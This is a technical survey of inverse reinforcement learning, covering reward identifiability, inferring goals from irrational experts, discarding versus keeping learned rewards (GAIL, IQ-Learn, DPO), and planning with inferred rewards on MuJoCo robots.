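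Researchers can shrink the feasible set by assuming more about the reward. Cao and colleagues considered rewards that depend only on the state, which would exclude the alternative reward above because it scores two actions from the start differently. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. When each action's outcome is certain, a noisy expert's policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Otherwise an observer can add a bonus to one group of states and a compensating penalty to the group that always follows it without changing the policy. The theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, which would be false for an operator who dislikes sharp turns wherever they happen.

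A fixed deadline can also help identify the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies noisy experts who act for a set number of steps in a deterministic environment. It distinguishes between identifying the total reward of each trip and identifying the reward of each step. An observer can always recover the totals, up to a constant, from how often the expert takes each trip. Recovering the step rewards means solving a system with one equation per trip and one unknown per state-action pair. The left/right environment gives only two equations for four unknowns.

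Suppose every state-action pair is reachable from every other. For a long enough deadline, the equations then have a single solution, up to a constant, exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. This condition is met if there is even one place where the agent can stand still. Deadlines help because the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ in the shaping formula does not vanish when a trip stops at a deadline instead of at the end of the task. If trips of equal length can finish anywhere, shaping changes their relative totals, and the expert would behave differently. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay put. The result doesn't help with the delivery operator, whose trips end on arrival.

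When chance determines where each action leads, demonstrations can fail to provide any information about the reward. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action sends the agent to a random state. Even if one state is worth 10 more than the rest, the expert can't seek it out, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states were worth the same.

Other kinds of evidence can separate rewards that demonstrations cannot. We can watch the same expert under different dynamics, or ask a person to compare fragments of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between arbitrary fragments, with a known amount of noise, determine the reward of every possible step. In the left/right environment, we could ask whether leaving A is better than nothing happening. Under the standard model, an expert with the true reward would agree 73% of the time, and one with the alternative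 reward 5% of the time. Comparing whole trips would not help, because the totals are the same.

More demonstrations of the same kind reduce only statistical error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for estimating a reward from limited data, but the reward being estimated is one that a least-squares rule selects from the feasible set. Even unlimited data would lead to that selected reward, whether or not it was the true one.

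### Experts who make systematic mistakes

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. An operator who has never heard of a shortcut will never take it, and an algorithm that assumes errors are random will infer that the operator dislikes it. To interpret the behaviour correctly, the algorithm has to jointly infer the operator's goals and how the operator pursues them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represented the way of pursuing goals as a *planner*, $p$, which turns a reward into a policy. A planner includes all of a person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and looks for a pair such that

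$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it is given. Suppose an expert always goes left in the small environment above. The expert might want to reach A and be rational, want to avoid A and systematically do the opposite of what would help, or want nothing and turn left by reflex. Watching the expert in more environments does not show which explanation is right, since each can be extended to cover whatever the expert does there.

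This ambiguity matters for a machine that tries to serve the person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, under some reward its *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable return, is at least half the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward generates the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines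 a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These useless explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.

A sensible explanation probably needs more code, because it must specify details such as how far irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible pair of reward and planner from one in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner minimises it instead of maximising it. Making both changes takes hardly any code and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

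Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The claim that every reward fits some planner is trivially true. The simplicity results assume a programming language in which these manipulations are short, which is reasonable for ordinary languages. The claim that sensible explanations are complex rests on evidence from psychology and past failures to find a simple one, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture.

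People infer goals from behaviour all the time and often agree, which the argument does not rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that a person searches a little way ahead, acts and then plans again. Their model can therefore infer a goal even when the plan fails. It will help to the extent that people fail because they plan only a little way ahead, and not because of, say, a false belief.

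The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers a proposal for building helpful AI that observes what users say and do, infers their preferences, and helps satisfy them. Limited data and computing power make this difficult in practice, but Christiano argues that the problem remains unsolved even in its "easy" version, which removes both limits. A model that perfectly predicts what someone will do also predicts their mistakes, and its accuracy does not show which actions are mistakes.

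In a reply to Christiano's essay, one reader explained that the easy problem is *ambitious value learning* with unlimited computation and behavioural data. Ambitious value learning is the project of inferring human values well enough for a powerful AI to optimise them. Some have questioned whether behaviour is the right evidence, since people's words and actions both conceal some of their desires. Looking inside the brain might reveal more, but an observer would still need a way to tell which of the processes found there are goals and which are errors.

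Christiano argues that the difficulty comes from trying to find a better policy than the demonstrator's. A robot that only has to drive as well as its operator can copy the operator's route, even if it misses a shortcut, without anyone deciding whether the route was a mistake.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguous reward causes trouble depends on what the reward is used for. In Skalse and colleagues' formal account, ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. By this standard, demonstrations from an optimal expert are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

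This test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the ambiguity could cost. They assign each use a loss, which depends on the unknown true reward $r$ and on what the engineer decides to deploy. Write $J_p(\pi, r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$. If the purpose is to imitate the expert, the loss of deploying $\pi$ is

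$$\left|J_p(\pi_E, r) - J_p(\pi, r)\right|$$

If the purpose is to plan under new dynamics $p'$, the loss is

$$\max_{\pi'} J_{p'}(\pi', r) - J_{p'}(\pi, r)$$

An exact copy of the expert has zero imitation loss under every reward, so the engineer does not need to know which reward is true. In planning, however, the engineer compares a policy with the best one for the new dynamics, and the best policy may depend on which feasible reward is true.

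The demonstrations from the operator who always goes round the block show that the cost of meeting a crowd, $c$, is at least 1 when measured in minutes. If the engineer is also sure that $c$ is no more than 10, its possible values run from 1 to 10. Going round the block is the best choice for all of them as long as the streets stay open. If the council closes the block, the robot must choose between the school gate, at a cost of $2 + c$, and the park, at a cost of 5. The school gate is better if $c$ is below 3, and the park is better if $c$ is above 3.

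Most existing methods, according to Lazzati and Metelli, take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and proceed as though it were the true one. An algorithm that happened to settle on $c = 1$ would send the robot past the school, and if the true cost were 10, the robot would lose seven minutes' worth of return. Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose worst loss over the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ is smallest:

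$$\min_{x} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r, x)$$

Here $x$ is whatever the engineer deploys and $L$ is the loss for the intended use. Taking the park loses at most two minutes, when $c$ is 1, so a robot that must commit to one route should take it. Lazzati and Metelli point out that several imitation algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, already work this way.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the approach with a simulated person, Alice, whose reward depends on which of three objects she passes on a road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true difference in return was 0.39, but after one demonstration and five comparisons, the feasible set still allowed any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The worst-case method picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much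 as 1.64, twice that amount. Even so, the data did not establish which policy Alice prefers, because the range includes both positive and negative differences.

The worst-case loss is therefore not guaranteed to be small. When it is too large, the engineer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. The worst-case choice can also be hard to compute, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, is designed to compare two policies, as in Alice's case, not to plan a new one.

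The method is also sensitive to rewards that are barely plausible. If the engineer in the street example had capped the penalty for a crowd at 4 minutes instead of 10, the school gate could lose at most one minute and the park two, and the recommendation would flip. A probability distribution over rewards would give extreme cases less influence, but someone has to justify the probabilities.

The bound holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. If an operator overlooks a shortcut, the set may exclude their true reward, because their driving is not optimal under it. Lazzati and Metelli can enlarge the set to include every reward under which the expert's return is within a chosen amount of the best possible. The engineer then has to choose that amount, but the demonstrations do not reveal how far from optimal the operator is.

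## Why is the reward usually discarded after training?

Engineers usually discard the reward because they wanted a policy and training has produced one, rather than because an ambiguous reward is hard to trust. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should learn a reward when the learner's goal is usually to act like the expert and researchers judge many IRL algorithms by the resulting actions. Using the reward during operation would also slow a robot down, because the robot would have to predict where each action leads.

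### An optimal policy has already used the reward

The main argument for discarding the reward is that it would hold no further information about the expert if the reinforcement learning stage found an optimal policy. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) concede this in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, though they argue for keeping the reward.

The Bellman equation implies that, in every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. A robot that kept the reward and used it to compare actions in the same dynamics would calculate the same totals, so it could never find a better action than the policy's.

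In the delivery robot example, maximum-entropy IRL inferred weights of −1.04 per minute and −3.12 per crowd. Under these weights, the routes past the school gate and through the park each score −5.20, and the route round the block scores −3.12. A policy that maximises this reward goes round the block, and so does a robot that plans each trip by consulting the weights again. The argument doesn't require the weights to be right, because if they are wrong, the policy and the planner make the same mistake.

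### What the discriminator knows at the end

In adversarial imitation, the reward can become useless even as a description of the task. For a single state-action pair, GAIL's discriminator maximises

$$\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D) + \rho_\pi \log D$$

where $D$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives

$$D^* = \frac{\rho_\pi}{\rho_{\pi_E} + \rho_\pi}$$

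*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced this kind of training, gives the same formula with the two sources swapped. Once the learner matches the expert, $\rho_\pi = \rho_{\pi_E}$ and $D^* = 1/2$. The learner's reward, $-\log D$, is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for every pair it produces.

After one update in the earlier example, the learner took the school route on 38% of trips, while the operator took it on 10%. If we treat each route as a single action, an ideal discriminator gives the school route a reward of 0.23 and the block route, which the learner took too rarely, a reward of 1.13. This difference pushes the learner toward the block route. Once the learner's choices match the operator's, all three routes get 0.69, and nothing in the reward shows that the operator dislikes crowds.

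A constant reward cannot rank trips of equal length, and it ranks trips of different lengths badly. A robot that collected 0.69 per step until it reached the door would maximize its reward by never arriving. The formula is also undefined for pairs that neither the expert nor the learner produces, such as driving along the edge of the kerb, so a saved discriminator's score there depends on how the network extrapolates.

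Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) likewise concludes that the cost function cannot be recovered from it. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov describe a related problem with language models. When the policy is optimal, a critic that has to recognise expert answers can do no better than chance, and its uninformative feedback made their training unstable.

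AIRL's discriminator has a different form, $D = e^f/(e^f + \pi)$, so its learned function $f$ does not become constant. The discriminator equals one half when $f = \log \pi$. An engineer who saves $f$ can still use it to rank actions, but could get the same ranking from the policy, which they already have.

### Reading a reward off a policy

The logarithm of a policy can itself serve as a reward. For a noisy expert with the temperature $\lambda$ set to 1, rearranging the formula that Cao and colleagues derived from the entropy-regularised Bellman equations gives

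$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

The right side is the reward $r$ after potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. Using the log-probabilities as the reward therefore leads to the same behaviour as using $r$, as long as the dynamics stay the same.

In the left/right environment, the noisy expert goes left with probability 0.731. The log-probabilities of going left and right are −0.313 and −1.313, which differ by 1, exactly as the true totals do.

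| Step | True reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Left", from the start to A | 0 | −0.31 |
| "Right", from the start to B | 0 | −1.31 |
| Leaving A | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving B | 0 | 0 |
| **Total through A** | **1** | **−0.31** |
| **Total through B** | **0** | **−1.31** |

An engineer who deleted the reward could rebuild an equivalent one from the policy, provided that the engineer knows the temperature and the policy is stochastic. The same conditions apply when inferring a reward from a noisy expert.

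A more serious limit is that the policy preserves the inferred reward only if the second stage succeeded, because the log-probabilities give a reward for which the *trained* policy is optimal. If training stops early, when the learner goes left only 60% of the time, the log-probabilities differ by 0.41, although the reward used in training made A better by 1.

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) builds an imitation method on this correspondence. The policy is the exponential of the learned Q-function, normalised in each state, so one function supplies both the policy and the reward. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards. Each Q-function also determines its best policy, so the method can maximise a single objective instead of training a policy against a discriminator.

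With one demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, IQ-Learn reached a return of 5,227, compared with the expert's 5,313 and GAIL's 233. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. This is good evidence that a method can discard the separate reward model and still yield a meaningful reward. More than one reward can still explain the demonstrations, and a penalty on reward size helps to select one. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics.

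### Rewards inside language models

The same algebra changed how engineers train language models on human preferences. In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's score, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. RLHF uses comparisons instead of demonstrations, but it has the same two stages as imitation through IRL.

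Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the second stage. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

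Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible answer. But the standard model of human comparisons uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Engineers can therefore adjust the language model directly until its implied rewards predict which answers people chose. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and fine-tuning has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implied rewards differ by $\log 4$, which predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

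Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning stage. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

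Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward that fits the comparison model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The missing term never affects which answer is best for a given prompt, but without it the implied rewards of answers to different prompts are not comparable. Anyone who wants the implied reward later has to keep the reference model as well as the trained one.

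Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, applied the idea to demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in answers written by an expert. This is behavioural cloning in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the state. Li and colleagues proved that, with no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward, this training has the same objective as IQ-Learn, because the value terms cancel along each answer, leaving only the log-probabilities of the expert's tokens. A fine-tuned model therefore defines a reward for every token, although nobody trained a reward model.

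The raw log-probabilities make a poor training signal. None of them is above zero, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a model that maximises the total learns to stop early. Li and colleagues instead used

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one illustration, they altered a correct answer about overtime pay so that it multiplied the hourly rate by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The recovered reward was low at the wrong digit and changed little for most other tokens.

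They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and trained them further on the recovered reward, using the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the models that had only been fine-tuned. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, where 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Reward at each token | Same reward, paid only at the end | Without subtracting the halfway copy |
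|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

On two other sets of prompts, the token-level reward won 57% to 67% of comparisons. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of multi-turn conversation, rose by 0.2 to 0.5.

These results support the claim that a policy contains a usable reward, but they fit less well with the claim that consulting it is pointless. A model already optimal for a reward gains nothing from more training on it. The subtraction probably explains much of the gain, because the models did not improve without it. The difference between the two copies measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed, and training on this difference pushes the model further in the same direction.

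Li and colleagues also bound the error in an inferred reward by the error in the policy, measured as the distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's. The bound requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no extra penalty. The bound therefore does not directly cover the reward used in the experiments, and offers less reassurance to anyone planning to recover that reward later.

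### Imitation with fewer parts

Some methods leave the engineer with no inferred reward to discard. Barde, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, removed the reinforcement learning stage from adversarial imitation by building the discriminator out of two policies:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \prod_t \pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

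Here $\tau$ is a recorded trip, $\pi_G$ is the learner's current policy and $\tilde\pi$ is a trainable one. The dynamics affect the probability of $\tau$ equally under both policies, so they cancel. Training adjusts $\tilde\pi$ until $D$ picks out the expert's trips as well as possible, and the learner then adopts $\tilde\pi$.

Suppose the learner in the left/right environment starts by choosing at random, while the expert goes left 73.1% of the time. The best discriminator gives a left turn a 59% probability of coming from the expert, because 0.731/(0.731 + 0.5) = 0.59. The discriminator's formula gives that number only if $\tilde\pi$ goes left 73.1% of the time, so solving the classification problem also recovers the expert's policy.

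In practice, Barde and colleagues alternate between collecting trips and briefly training the classifier. Their methods matched or beat earlier ones on all but one of their tasks. Scoring whole trips worked poorly when trips were very long or varied in length, but scoring short stretches or single steps fixed this.

*Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) keeps reinforcement learning but removes reward inference. The reward is 1 for any state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 for any other. The learner can earn close to 1 per step only by staying where the expert went and doing what the expert did there. One run of reinforcement learning is enough, since the reward never changes.

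Ciosek proved that with enough data, the learner's average reward per step comes within $\eta$ of the expert's under any reward between 0 and 1. A sufficient number of recorded steps is

$$N \ge \max\left\{800\,|S|,\; 450\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}\frac{\tau_{\text{mix}}^3}{\eta^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ measures how quickly the expert's position stops depending on where it started. With 100 states, a $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ of 2, an $\eta$ of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 5%, that comes to 64 million steps. The experiments needed far less. On four simulated movement tasks, 16 recorded episodes were enough for good results, with a smoother reward based on the distance to the nearest demonstrated pair, which the proof does not cover. Training on Hopper took 99 minutes, compared with 214 for GAIL.

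The guarantee applies only to experts who always do the same thing in the same state. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, so a single run may not reproduce an operator who goes round the block on eight trips out of ten. SQIL, an earlier method, also gives a reward of 1 for the expert's data, but it gives 0 for the learner's own, even for identical state-action pairs. Ciosek shows that the average reward for a pair is then $\rho_{\pi_E}/(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)$, which falls to one half as the learner improves. Barde and colleagues found that this decay could destabilise training.

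Discarding Ciosek's reward loses nothing if someone keeps the demonstrations, because the reward is only a list of what the expert did. It does not estimate why the expert did it, so it could not help a robot choose between two streets the expert never used.

### What the case for discarding assumes

Perfect optimisation is the assumption most likely to fail. Qi and colleagues call it far from reality, partly because a discriminator's reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

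Even a perfect optimiser can find only the best policy that the learner can represent. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that much of the theory of imitation assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy, an assumption they consider impractical. For continuous actions such as steering angles, Barde and colleagues follow common practice and use a normal distribution, which has a single peak. It cannot represent an operator who passes a lamp post sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right but never drives straight at it. The learned policy may therefore give some probability to angles that hit the post, and the robot could still use a reward that penalised collisions to identify which angles to avoid.

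The argument also depends on the dynamics staying the same. If "left" began to lead to B and "right" to A, the true reward would favour "right", but the log-probabilities from the old policy would still favour "left".

Finally, the case for discarding the reward is only about which action the robot takes. Someone who wants to check what the robot was trained to value needs the reward of each step, but a log-probability combines that reward with the value of everything expected to follow. In the left/right environment, the expert values only leaving A, yet the log-probability of that step is zero.

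## Does planning with the kept reward improve an already trained policy?

The case for discarding the reward assumes that the policy has already learned everything it could from the reward. Qi and colleagues checked this on policies that GAIL had trained to move simulated robots. They used the inferred reward to score the expert's and the learner's behaviour, then plotted both sets of scores. The plots would have coincided if the learner had matched the expert, but they visibly differed on all three robots.

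This gap could make a saved reward useful. A discriminator that can still tell the learner from the expert might be able to rank actions, but a discriminator trained against a perfect imitator cannot.

The plots alone do not show whether the reward can improve the trained policy. The demonstrations contained only 200 state-action pairs per robot, and a discriminator that had memorised some of them would score the expert higher without giving the learner any way to improve. Qi and colleagues therefore kept the reward and let the robot use it while acting.

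### Looking ahead before each step

*Decision-time planning* means comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions before each step, instead of acting directly from the policy. Qi and colleagues' method, Imitation with Planning at Test-time (IMPLANT), does this with a trained policy, the inferred reward $r_\phi$ and an estimated value function $V_\psi$. At every step, the robot does the following:

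1. Sample $B$ candidate actions from the policy.
2. Simulate each candidate, then let the policy choose the remaining actions until $H$ steps have passed.
3. Score each simulated path.
4. Carry out the first action of the best path, observe the new state and start again.

The score adds the inferred rewards along the path to the estimated value of the state where the simulation stops:

$$\hat R = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_\phi(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H V_\psi(s_{t+H})$$

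Suppose the delivery robot has drifted towards the kerb, and the policy proposes either carrying on or steering left. With $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, carrying on earns 0.9 and then 0.4, and ends in a state worth 3, for a score of 0.9 + 0.36 + 2.43 = 3.69. Steering left earns 0.7 and then 0.9, and ends in a state worth 5, for a score of 5.56. The robot steers left, even though carrying on has the higher immediate reward. It then discards the rest of the simulated path and plans again from wherever it ends up.

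In theory, planning with the kept reward should help. If the scores are exact, choosing the best of several proposals and then following the policy gives an expected return at least as high as following the policy throughout, and this remains true if the choice is repeated at every step. Planning cannot improve a policy that is already optimal. However, the guarantee applies to return under the *inferred* reward, and picking the highest score also favours actions that the reward overrates.

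### Results on three simulated robots

Qi and colleagues used three standard tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a robot learns to move forward. The robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. An expert trained on the true reward supplied four recorded episodes per task, from which the researchers kept every twentieth step. They ran each method with five random seeds and measured its average return under the true reward, which none of the imitators had access to.

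| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,570 | 9,892 | 4,585 |
| Behavioural cloning | 127 | −359 | 153 |
| GAIL policy | 3,506 | 4,059 | 3,847 |
| Inferred reward with a random policy | 319 | −284 | 2 |
| IMPLANT | 3,633 | 5,240 | 4,403 |

IMPLANT took its policy, reward and value function from a trained GAIL agent, so the comparison with GAIL isolates the effect of adding a planner. IMPLANT improved on GAIL by about 4% on Hopper, 29% on HalfCheetah and 14% on Walker2d, an average of 15.7%.

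The percentages are slightly misleading about where planning helped most. On Walker2d, planning closed about three quarters of the gap between GAIL and the expert. On HalfCheetah, it closed only a fifth, and the robot still earned little more than half the expert's return. The reported spread on HalfCheetah was 728 for GAIL and 924 for IMPLANT, so five seeds give only a rough estimate of the improvement. On Hopper, GAIL had already nearly matched the expert, which left little to gain, but planning made the results more consistent, reducing the spread from 337 to 50.

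Qi and colleagues also tried the planner on Hopper with a policy and reward from Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), which doesn't use a discriminator. This policy was already within 1% of the expert, and planning raised its return only from 3,552 to 3,563, as the theory predicts.

### Misleading inputs and noise

The planner made a bigger difference when conditions changed after training. In one kind of test, an input that was informative during training became uninformative. In one version, the researchers added the robot's previous action to its observations during training, then replaced it with random noise during testing. Consecutive actions in the demonstrations are very similar, so a learner can do well in training by repeating its last action. In another version, the extra input was a signal that equalled 1 whenever the robot was moving fast, and the test held it at 0.

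The other tests added random noise to the movements. *Motor noise* changes the command the robot carries out, as faulty hardware might. *Transition noise* changes the next state, to represent effects such as drag that a simulator might leave out. The table shows the average return of the GAIL policy followed by that of IMPLANT. The numbers in the first column are the standard deviations of the noise.

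| Test | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading previous action | 579 → 1,717 | 1,367 → 3,890 | 2,052 → 3,891 |
| Misleading speed signal | 1,733 → 3,642 | 2,492 → 5,465 | 2,628 → 4,527 |
| Motor noise, 0.1 | 2,572 → 3,209 | 3,722 → 4,317 | 3,603 → 3,666 |
| Motor noise, 0.2 | 1,360 → 1,764 | 2,960 → 3,259 | 2,626 → 2,816 |
| Motor noise, 0.5 | 598 → 596 | 1,134 → 1,182 | 608 → 596 |
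| Motor noise, 1.0 | 252 → 269 | −413 → −416 | 185 → 214 |
| Transition noise, 0.001 | 3,209 → 3,557 | 4,113 → 5,212 | 3,835 → 4,373 |
| Transition noise, 0.002 | 2,672 → 2,844 | 4,066 → 5,080 | 3,689 → 4,202 |
| Transition noise, 0.005 | 1,377 → 1,301 | 3,865 → 4,716 | 2,096 → 2,653 |
| Transition noise, 0.01 | 616 → 598 | 3,506 → 4,087 | 856 → 1,293 |

With the misleading speed signal, IMPLANT did as well as it had without interference. It recovered less when the previous action was misleading, especially on Hopper, where it reached less than half the expert's return and its results varied widely.

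Much of this recovery is probably due to the planner's simulator, which still generated the extra input as it had during training. The misleading value therefore affected the policy's first proposals, but on later simulated steps the policy received the kind of input it had been trained on, so the planner could judge the proposals by what a properly functioning policy could do next. A real robot would have this advantage only if its engineers had a simulator in which the input still behaved normally.

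Planning no longer helped once the motor noise was strong enough. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the returns with and without planning were nearly the same on all three robots, and at 1.0 both methods had more or less failed. Motor commands in these tasks range from −1 to 1, so noise that strong overwhelms any action the planner chooses. The planner also did not account for the noise, because it made its predictions in the original, noise-free simulator.

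Planning helped less consistently under transition noise. The benefit disappeared on Hopper at a noise level of 0.005 but remained on the other two robots even at the highest level, where planning raised Walker2d's return by half. Qi and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.1% over the closest baseline across the changed conditions, but the improvements with misleading inputs were much larger than most of those with noise.

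Adding noise to the demonstrations while GAIL trains also prepares the policy for noise, and takes less computation than planning. On Hopper with motor noise of 0.1, this gave a return of 2,716, compared with 2,572 for ordinary GAIL and 3,209 for planning with IMPLANT. At 0.5 it did slightly better than IMPLANT, but all three methods performed badly.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

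The inferred reward was not enough without a trained policy. When Qi and colleagues used it to plan with a random policy instead, the robots barely moved forward. This does not necessarily mean the reward was bad. A planner can only choose among the actions it is given, and random actions are likely to make a walking robot fall whichever one comes first. Random actions also lead to states unlike those the discriminator was trained on, so its scores there may be unreliable.

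The planner's score for a simulated path also depends heavily on the value function. If the planner used the same discount factors as training and the reward were the same at every step, the rewards along the path would make up only 5% of the score on HalfCheetah, 22% on Walker2d and about 40% on Hopper. The value function would supply the rest. It estimates future inferred rewards, so the information still comes from the demonstrations, but an engineer who wanted to repeat these results would have to keep the value function as well as the reward.

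Qi and colleagues tested how the reward and the value function work together by simulating 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps with ten candidates. Intermediate horizons worked best. With a horizon of zero, the score comes entirely from the value function, while at 100 it consists mostly of accumulated rewards. They concluded that both the reward and the value function contain errors. Long simulations may also work less well because the imperfect policy chooses every action after the first.

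The result at zero is hard to interpret because the formula, taken literally, gives every candidate the same score, the value of the *current* state, so the planner has no basis for choosing. A useful test of the value function alone would have to score the state each action leads to.

The largest complication is that the planner could use the training simulator at every step, and the plain policy could not. In the tests without interference, this simulator predicted the consequences of each action perfectly. The improvement therefore measures the combined effect of the reward, the value function and an exact model of the dynamics, and we cannot attribute all of it to the reward.

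The planner also used the simulator heavily. On Hopper and Walker2d, it compared 20 candidates over 50 steps, which is 1,000 simulated steps for every real one. An episode of 1,000 steps would need a million simulated steps, as many as Ren and colleagues allowed their model-free methods for a whole training run. The simulations can run in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation. Training the policy for longer might work just as well, and a comparison using equal amounts of computation would show whether planning is better.

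On HalfCheetah, the planner achieved the largest percentage gain with far less search, comparing just two candidates over ten steps. The GAIL policy may have been making mistakes that even a brief look ahead could catch. The gain may also have come from rejecting unlucky draws, since the policy was stochastic and the planner picked the better of two samples. If the GAIL baseline also sampled its actions, using the policy's average action might have produced some of the same improvement without a reward or a simulator.

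### Tests on other robots

Later experiments address some of these doubts. In *Get Back Here*, Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023) pointed out that IMPLANT had been tested only on simple movement tasks, and that GAIL cannot be deployed from recordings alone because it needs practice. Their planner, POIR, used behavioural cloning to propose actions and predicted the results with a model trained on 200 human demonstrations of a simulated robot arm. Its reward was high for states close to the demonstrations, so the planner favoured actions that would return the arm to those states. The reward was not designed to represent the expert's goal.

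In a task of putting a can in a bin, planning made almost no difference when the arm started in its usual position. When the starting position varied more than it had in the demonstrations, planning raised the success rate by 20% to 30%. This improvement didn't require the true simulator. As with IMPLANT, the planner needed good proposals, and it never succeeded without the cloned policy. Reinforcement learning on one of the same rewards never succeeded either, which is evidence that planning can use a reward even where ordinary policy training fails.

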